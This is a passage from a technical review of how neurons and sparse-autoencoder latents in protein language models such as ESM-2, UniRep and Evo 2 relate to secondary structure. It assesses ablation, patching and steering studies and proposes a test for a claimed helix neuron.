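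A 2026 study of DNA models shows how a plausible label can fail on new data. The developers of Evo 2 associated one of its latents with prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this latent on other genomes and found that it was cleanly active in the prophages of some but noisy or misplaced in others. This unevenness could not have been predicted from the latent's best examples. Its average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal vectors. That is respectable for a single latent, and much closer to the whole model's performance than unit 341 appears to be.

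Other work from 2026 extends the method but does not settle the comparison with neurons. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026) reports that autoencoders on Biohub's new models revealed a hierarchy of concepts, starting with basic amino acid chemistry. *PairSAE* (2026) applies autoencoders to the vectors that represent pairs of residues in models that predict the joint structure of several molecules. These vectors are a natural place to look for strands because strands bond to one another, but the models learn from known structures and not from sequences alone.

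In an open peer review of InterPLM, a reviewer asked how robust the latents are to changes in the sequence. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* partly answers this. It matched latents to functional annotations and compared their activations before and after mutations that replace one amino acid. Mutations that pushed a matched latent below its normal activation at more positions did more damage to the protein's function in laboratory experiments. This is a stronger test than another match with a database because the latents had not been fitted to those experiments.

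A similar test for helices could be applied to both latents and neurons. Replacing a residue in the middle of a short helix with proline should disrupt the helix, while replacing it with alanine usually should not. If a unit tracks the helix, the proline substitution should lower its activation at neighboring residues as well as at the mutated one, and by more than a running average of helix propensity would predict. The activation of a unit that detects amino acid types would change only at the mutated residue.

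## What happens when neurons are changed

To find out whether a model uses a neuron to make predictions, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes. Several teams have done this in protein language models, but mostly with large groups of neurons or with latents, and mostly for tasks other than predicting secondary structure.

### What an intervention can show

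Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a neutral value. If the predictions get worse, the neuron was necessary, at least on those inputs. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the neuron, because another neuron may carry the same information. For example, if two neurons both signal a helix and later layers respond when either is active, ablating one changes nothing. The effect appears only when both are ablated.

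To test whether a few units are sufficient for a prediction, one can keep their activations intact, replace those of all other units and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. One can also raise a unit's activation where there is no helix and check whether the model starts to predict amino acids that suit a helix.

The effect also has to be specific, because deleting almost anything from a network does some damage. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some of its neurons activate when only one digit fits in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers ablated the neurons for one cell. The correct digit's probability there fell by 0.59, and its logit, the score before conversion to a probability, fell by 11.4. In the other cell, the correct digit's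 logit rose by 0.66. The second cell is a control within the same run, and a protein with both a helix and a strand would allow a similar comparison.

### Choosing the replacement value

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of MLP neurons in text models, compares four replacements:

| Replacement | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the neuron's average over a separate set of inputs |
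| Resampling | the value the neuron takes on some other input |
| Patching | the value the neuron takes on one particular input, chosen for contrast |

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is the simplest way to remove its effect, but often a bad one. Suppose 40% of residues are in helices, and an MLP neuron's activation averages 2.6 at those residues and 1.6 at the rest, which gives an overall mean of 2.0. The neuron adds its activation times its output vector *v* to the residual stream. At a typical helix residue, zeroing the activation removes 2.6*v*, including a constant 2.0*v* that later layers receive at every residue and have adapted to during training. Setting the activation to its overall mean removes only the 0.6*v* that distinguishes a helix. Zeroing could therefore do a lot of damage even if nothing in the model responds to the difference between 2.6 and 1.6.

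Patching gives the most control if the two inputs differ in little besides the property of interest. Its results depend heavily on the choice of the second input, as the work on repeats below shows.

In UniRep, the replacement also has to happen at every residue, because the network keeps a memory separate from the hidden state and a unit changed at one residue can return to nearly its old value at the next. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit fixed at every step.

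### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and for MLP neurons it is easy to see why. Ignoring normalization, changing the activation of a last-layer neuron from *a* to *a*′ changes the logit of amino acid *b* by

Δ(b) = (a′ − a) × (v · r_b)

where r_b is the vector that the output layer uses to score *b*. Whether the neuron is selective for helices depends on *a*, which its input weights determine. Its effect also depends on *v*, which training sets separately. A perfect helix detector with a very short *v* would hardly affect any prediction. A neuron with the same large activation at every residue would have no selectivity at all, but removing it could ruin the predictions. ESM-2's outlier coordinate 1542 may be important partly in this way.

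In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found the same mismatch in image classifiers. When they deleted units, a unit's selectivity for one class of images poorly predicted how much accuracy the classifier lost.

Pomerants and colleagues found neurons in the protein language models ESM-3 and ESM-C that are more active inside repeated segments than outside them. Many of these neurons lowered the probability of the correct amino acid on average, although one would expect them to help the models complete repeats.

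### Knowledge neurons for enzymes

An early attempt to find important neurons in a protein model kept some and deleted the rest. Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have (2023), in *Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 model to sort 11,731 enzymes into six classes, which it did with 91.31% accuracy on a random fifth of the data. They looked for "knowledge neurons" in the small networks that compute the queries, keys and values for the attention steps, so these are not MLP neurons. They ranked them by average activation or by integrated gradients, an estimate of how strongly the output depends on a neuron's weights. Then they set the weights of all but the top-ranked neurons to zero. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

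| Share of neurons kept | Random choice | Ranked by activation | Ranked by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.98 | 28.50 | 35.50 |
| 25% | 8.78 | 28.42 | 31.22 |
| 10% | 18.66 | 28.89 | 28.90 |
| 1% | 18.66 | 29.65 | 29.65 |

The chosen neurons beat random ones at every size, and Nori and colleagues conclude that the methods find knowledge neurons. I think the table supports a much weaker claim. No reduced model comes close to 91%, and keeping 1% of the neurons by activation works slightly better than keeping 50%, which is odd if the additional 49% hold relevant knowledge. The repeated scores of 18.66 and 29.65 would make sense if the damaged models put nearly every enzyme in the same class, because accuracy would then be about the share of enzymes in that class. This is only a guess, since it would require the classes to be less equal in size than the paper describes.

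Nori and colleagues also ranked the neurons on the same test set they used to measure accuracy, and they did not examine what any individual neuron responds to.

### Neurons that complete repeats

The study of repeats by Pomerants and colleagues is more careful. To produce the altered sequence, they replaced every amino acid in the unmasked copy of the repeat with its best-scoring substitute in BLOSUM62, a table of how readily evolution exchanges one amino acid for another. They then needed to know how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two predictions. Patching ESM-C's 110,000 or so neurons one at a time on 500 sequences would take about 55 million runs, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

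score(i) = (âᵢ − aᵢ) × average of ∂L/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ and âᵢ are the neuron's activations on the original and altered sequences, and L is the log probability of the correct amino acid. The gradient is an average over five steps between the two inputs. This method is called attribution patching with integrated gradients.

Pomerants and colleagues tested the ranking by making real replacements and measuring faithfulness, a score that differs from accuracy and equals 1, or 100%, when no performance is lost. Suppose the average log probability of the correct amino acid is −0.1 in the intact model and −2.1 with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 80% then means an average of −0.5, which is 80% of the way from −2.1 to −0.1. That corresponds to a typical probability of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the intact model and 0.12 with everything replaced.

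ESM-3 needed 3% of the MLP neurons in each layer to reach roughly 80%, which is still more than 5,000 neurons in total. ESM-C needed about 7%, or more than 7,000. The repeat task therefore uses a limited part of the network, but this result doesn't show that any single neuron is necessary.

The controls are good. Altering a segment on the other side of the masked copy, at the same distance, harmed the predictions much less than altering the repeat. Shuffling the repeat instead of substituting similar amino acids recovered 83% of the same neurons.

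For helices, however, the BLOSUM62 substitutions are a very poor contrast, because swapping similar amino acids need not change a segment's tendency to form a helix. The paper gives an example of a 16-residue segment whose average helix propensity, by Chou and Fasman's table, is 1.04 before the substitutions and 1.06 after. A neuron that tracked helices would probably have almost the same activation on both versions. Since a neuron's score is proportional to the change in its activation, its score would be near zero even if the model relied on it heavily. "Removing" the neuron would also have little effect, because the replacement value would be almost the same as the original.

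So the experiment can't rule out that either model has important helix neurons. A contrast suited to finding them would change the helix and as little else in the sequence as possible.

### Latents behind predicted contacts

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, found a much sharper contrast, with nearly identical inputs giving very different outputs. They studied how the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts contacts, which are pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein. They masked large parts of two proteins and scored the predicted contacts between two distant helices or strands in each. Revealing two more residues raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58 for the bacterial enzyme MetXA, and revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86 for DNA topoisomerase 2.

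They then patched latents from the autoencoders of Adams and colleagues, treating each latent at each position separately, which gave about 11 million latent–position pairs for MetXA. Keeping the original values of 2,401 pairs (0.022%) preserved 70% of the score. For topoisomerase, 1,801 pairs (0.015%) were enough.

Nainani and colleagues could label some of these latents. In early layers they responded to short motifs, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. In later layers they responded to whole protein domains. To test whether the motif latents drive the domain latents, the researchers used path patching, which has two steps:

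1. Give the motif latent its value from the masked input and record the value that the domain latent then takes.
2. Start again with the original input, change only the domain latent to the recorded value and measure the change in the contact score.

Many of the links tested this way lowered the score. ESM-2 seems to recognize the protein's domain from a few motifs and predict contacts based on that domain. This matters for helix neurons because it suggests that a model can predict structure accurately without relying much on a general signal for helices or strands.

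The evidence covers only two proteins, though, and many important latents remain unlabeled. A few of these could track helices. The autoencoders also miss part of the computation. When all the latents in layer 8 were patched, the part of topoisomerase's vectors that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was still enough to keep the score at 0.59.

In a preliminary ablation experiment on the smallest ESM-2 model, Setlur and colleagues weakened a latent associated with backbone shape and measured the predicted contacts. The contacts changed consistently with the strength of the ablation, which is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Contact maps are particularly useful for studying strands because two paired strands appear as a line of contacts between distant parts of the sequence.

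### Steering toward helices and zinc fingers

Steering changes a model's activations to change what it generates. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector is typically the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of proteins. According to *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025), the method is promising because proteins with and without a given property form partly separate clusters in the activations of ESM-2, ESM-3 and another model.

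The experiments closest to testing helix neurons change single latents or labeled neurons instead. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) target the zinc finger, a small domain in which cysteines and histidines hold a zinc ion. They run a random sequence through the smallest ESM-2 model, replace the chosen latent's activation *z* with *az* + *b*, and sample a new amino acid at every position from the model's altered predictions. They repeat this 100 times and keep the sequence on which the latent is most active.

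In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee and colleagues adapted this method to groups of neurons whose labels matched a search term. Hinjos and Urcelay used single latents from InterPLM, predicted the structures with ESMFold, and checked the results with DSSP.

| Study | Units changed | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
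| Banerjee and colleagues | neurons labeled "alpha" | helix | 5 helices covering 34% of one protein, plus 3 strands |
| Banerjee and colleagues | neurons labeled "beta" | strand | 4 strands in one protein, plus 1 helix |
| Banerjee and colleagues | neurons labeled "zinc finger" | zinc finger | 1 complete motif in 100 sequences |
| Villegas Garcia and Ansuini | two latents | zinc finger | 24 matches in 180 sequences |
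| Villegas Garcia and Ansuini | one latent | zinc finger | 3 matches in 180 sequences |
| Villegas Garcia and Ansuini | random latents, or none | zinc finger | no matches |
| Hinjos and Urcelay | one latent per target | helix, strand, coiled coil, zinc finger | consistent improvement for helix only |

The helix result of Banerjee and colleagues is weak. The secondary structure predictor PSIPRED gave a helix content of 34% for one generated sequence, which is about average for a protein. Their energy calculations indicate that essentially none of the generated proteins would fold. They compared the labeled neurons with random ones for biochemical properties such as molecular weight, but describe no such control for helices or strands.

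They also reversed the intervention. Multiplying the activations of the neurons for a low GRAVY score by a negative number had the opposite effect from the original steering, as expected if those neurons control the property. But for molecular weight, reversing either the "low" or the "high" neurons made the proteins heavier. The size of the changes may partly explain this result. They multiplied activations by 10 in one model and by 200 in another, which probably pushed the networks far outside the states they reached in training.

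The comparison with random latents makes the two-latent zinc finger result more convincing. Steering one latent produced three matches, which could easily be luck. If the matches were in three different sequences and steering had no effect, the chance that all three would fall in the steered set of 180 rather than the unsteered set of 180 is about 12%.

Hinjos and Urcelay's zinc finger latent detected zinc fingers very well, with an F1 of 0.907 by the lenient InterPLM measure, but clamping it to a chosen value never produced one. So the latent that best identifies a structure may be little use for producing it. The coiled coils they appeared to produce were ordinary helices that the detection software had counted as hits.

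Keeping the sequence on which the unit is most active is also a problem because it favors whatever the unit responds to, even if changing the unit has no useful effect on the predictions. A zinc finger in the final sequence may then show only that the latent detects zinc fingers. Choosing a round at random, or always taking the last one, would avoid this.

### More helix without a helix signal

Helices may be the easiest structure to produce by steering because the steered neuron doesn't need to encode them. If a neuron raised the scores of alanine, glutamate, leucine and lysine at every position, increasing its activation would fill the protein with amino acids that favor helices. ESMFold or PSIPRED would then predict more helix, although the neuron only changed the amino acid frequencies.

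Hinjos and Urcelay explain their result similarly. They say a helix depends on the propensities of residues within a short window, while strands and zinc fingers need residues far apart in the sequence to fit together. Banerjee and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to this problem because the "helix fraction" behind their labels is only the combined share of five amino acids in the sequence.

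A change in amino acid composition can even produce zinc finger motifs by chance. The classic motif has two cysteines separated by two to four residues, then 12 other residues, then two histidines separated by three to five. At ordinary amino acid frequencies, fewer than one in 100,000 random sequences of 30 residues would contain it. If steering raised cysteine and histidine to 20% of residues each, about 7% would. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini found 24 matches in 180 sequences (13%), so composition could account for a good part of their result. One of Banerjee and colleagues' near misses, HCCCCACACF, is more than half cysteine. However, ESMFold predicted that some of Villegas Garcia and Ansuini's sequences would form a beta hairpin next to a helix, as in a real zinc finger. This is evidence against the composition explanation, though the researchers judged the structures by eye.

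A simple control is to scramble each generated sequence and predict the structures of the scrambled versions. If these have as much helix as the original, composition explains the gain. A real helix signal should also leave a pattern in the order of the residues. In many helices, the water-avoiding residues lie on one side, and the hydrophobic moment measures this:

μ(θ) = √[ (Σ Hₙ cos nθ)² + (Σ Hₙ sin nθ)² ]

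where Hₙ is the tendency of residue *n* to avoid water and θ is the angle between successive residues, 100° for an alpha helix and roughly 170° for a strand. Steering toward helices should raise μ(100°) above its value in the scrambled sequences. A neuron that only changes composition would raise both about equally.

### Changing the structure with the sequence held fixed

Researchers can also avoid the composition problem by keeping the sequence fixed and changing only the activations that a structure predictor receives. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan and colleagues gave ESMFold the correct sequence of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein made almost entirely of helices, but changed a latent for hydrophobicity in the ESM-2 vectors that ESMFold uses. The predicted structure's exposed surface grew by 31.5%. Of four random latents changed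 for comparison, three had no effect, and the fourth changed the surface by about half a per cent.

This is a causal effect on predicted structure, but on surface area, not helices. Steering the latent the other way didn't simply reverse the effect, since the surface area barely changed at moderate strengths and grew by 16% at the highest. Keeping the input sequence fixed doesn't fully remove the problem of composition either, because ESM-2's vectors carry information about amino acid types. Parsan and colleagues suggest that the altered vectors may correspond to a different, more water-loving sequence.

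The most direct results on secondary structure come from *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of the structure predictor Boltz-1. Adding a helix direction to the vectors for single residues increased the helix content of the predicted structure, and adding a coil direction increased coil. In one protein that was not used to find the directions, steering converted helix to coil or coil to helix, depending on the direction added.

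A strand direction identified strands well but did not produce more of them. At the same place in the network, it left the share of strand unchanged and turned helix into coil. Across 13 layers, it never raised the strand share by more than 0.003. According to the paper, this is because strands depend on pairing, which Boltz-1 represents in separate vectors for pairs of residues. In that part of the network, information flows only from the pair vectors to the single-residue vectors, so the change couldn't reach the pairing. ESMFold has a similar division. *Structure, Not Sequence* found that the distance between two residues can be read from its pair vectors but hardly at all from its single-residue vectors.

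The study also tried to remove secondary structure by making the average vectors for helix, strand and coil equal. Helix and coil content stayed largely the same. But some of the information survived a similar erasure, because more flexible, quadratic readouts could still recover the labels. The result therefore doesn't show that the signal is unnecessary.

These directions span many coordinates in a model trained on known structures. They show that a helix signal can control predicted helices, but nobody has shown this for a single neuron in a model trained only on sequences.

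### A test for a claimed helix neuron

For an MLP neuron in an ESM model, a good test would run as follows.

1. **Choose the neuron** on one set of protein families and do everything else on other families with known structures.
2. **Ablate it.** Mask one residue at a time, at helix, strand and coil positions, and record the predicted probabilities of the 20 amino acids before and after replacing the neuron's activation with its average. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which ablated larger parts of the smallest ESM-2 model, did so both at the masked position alone and at every position. Using both versions here would show whether the neuron acts through neighboring residues.
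3. **Measure the shift away from helix-forming amino acids.** If p(b) is the predicted probability of amino acid *b* and P(b) its helix propensity, a suitable score is H = Σ p(b) ln P(b). Moving five percentage points from alanine to glycine, for example, lowers H by 0.046.
4. **Compare it with random neurons** from the same layer. They should cause a similar disturbance, so it makes sense to match them on the standard deviation of the activation times the length of the output vector.
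5. **Repeat the ablation on scrambled sequences.** *Retrieval and competition* used 20 of these alongside 20 real proteins. A neuron that responds only to overall composition should have about the same effect on both, while a helix neuron should have less to do in sequences that no longer form the original helices.
6. **Patch it between GA98 and GB98**, the designed proteins that differ in one residue but have different folds. Giving the neuron its GB98 value while the model processes GA98 should make the predictions less helix-like at positions that are helical only in GA98.
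7. **Check the structure.** For a neuron in the ESM-2 model behind ESMFold, keep the sequence fixed, change the neuron and run DSSP on the predicted structure. If the model generates new sequences instead, compare their helix content with that of scrambled copies. Increases in activation should stay within the range that natural proteins produce.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets out criteria for text models that would also work for protein models. Ablating the chosen neurons has to affect the target cases more than ablating random neurons does, leave the other cases nearly unchanged, and produce a larger difference in effect between the target and other cases than random ablation does. For a helix neuron, ablation should lower H at helix positions, leave it about the same at strand and coil positions, and produce a larger difference between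 these effects than ablating random neurons does.

If other neurons carry the same signal, ablating one may have little effect. Researchers should therefore ablate the best ten or 100 helix neurons together and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. An effect that appears only when the helix neurons are ablated together would mean that the model uses helix information without depending on any one neuron for it.

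No published study appears to have run this test, or even its second step, on a neuron claimed to track helices or strands. Unit 341 would be a good place to start, because UniRep predicts the next amino acid at every position. One could hold the unit at its average value in helices, then at its average value in strands, and see whether the predictions shift from alanine and glutamate toward valine and isoleucine. Repeating the experiment on random units, changed by the same number of standard deviations, would show whether disturbing any unit that much causes a similar shift.
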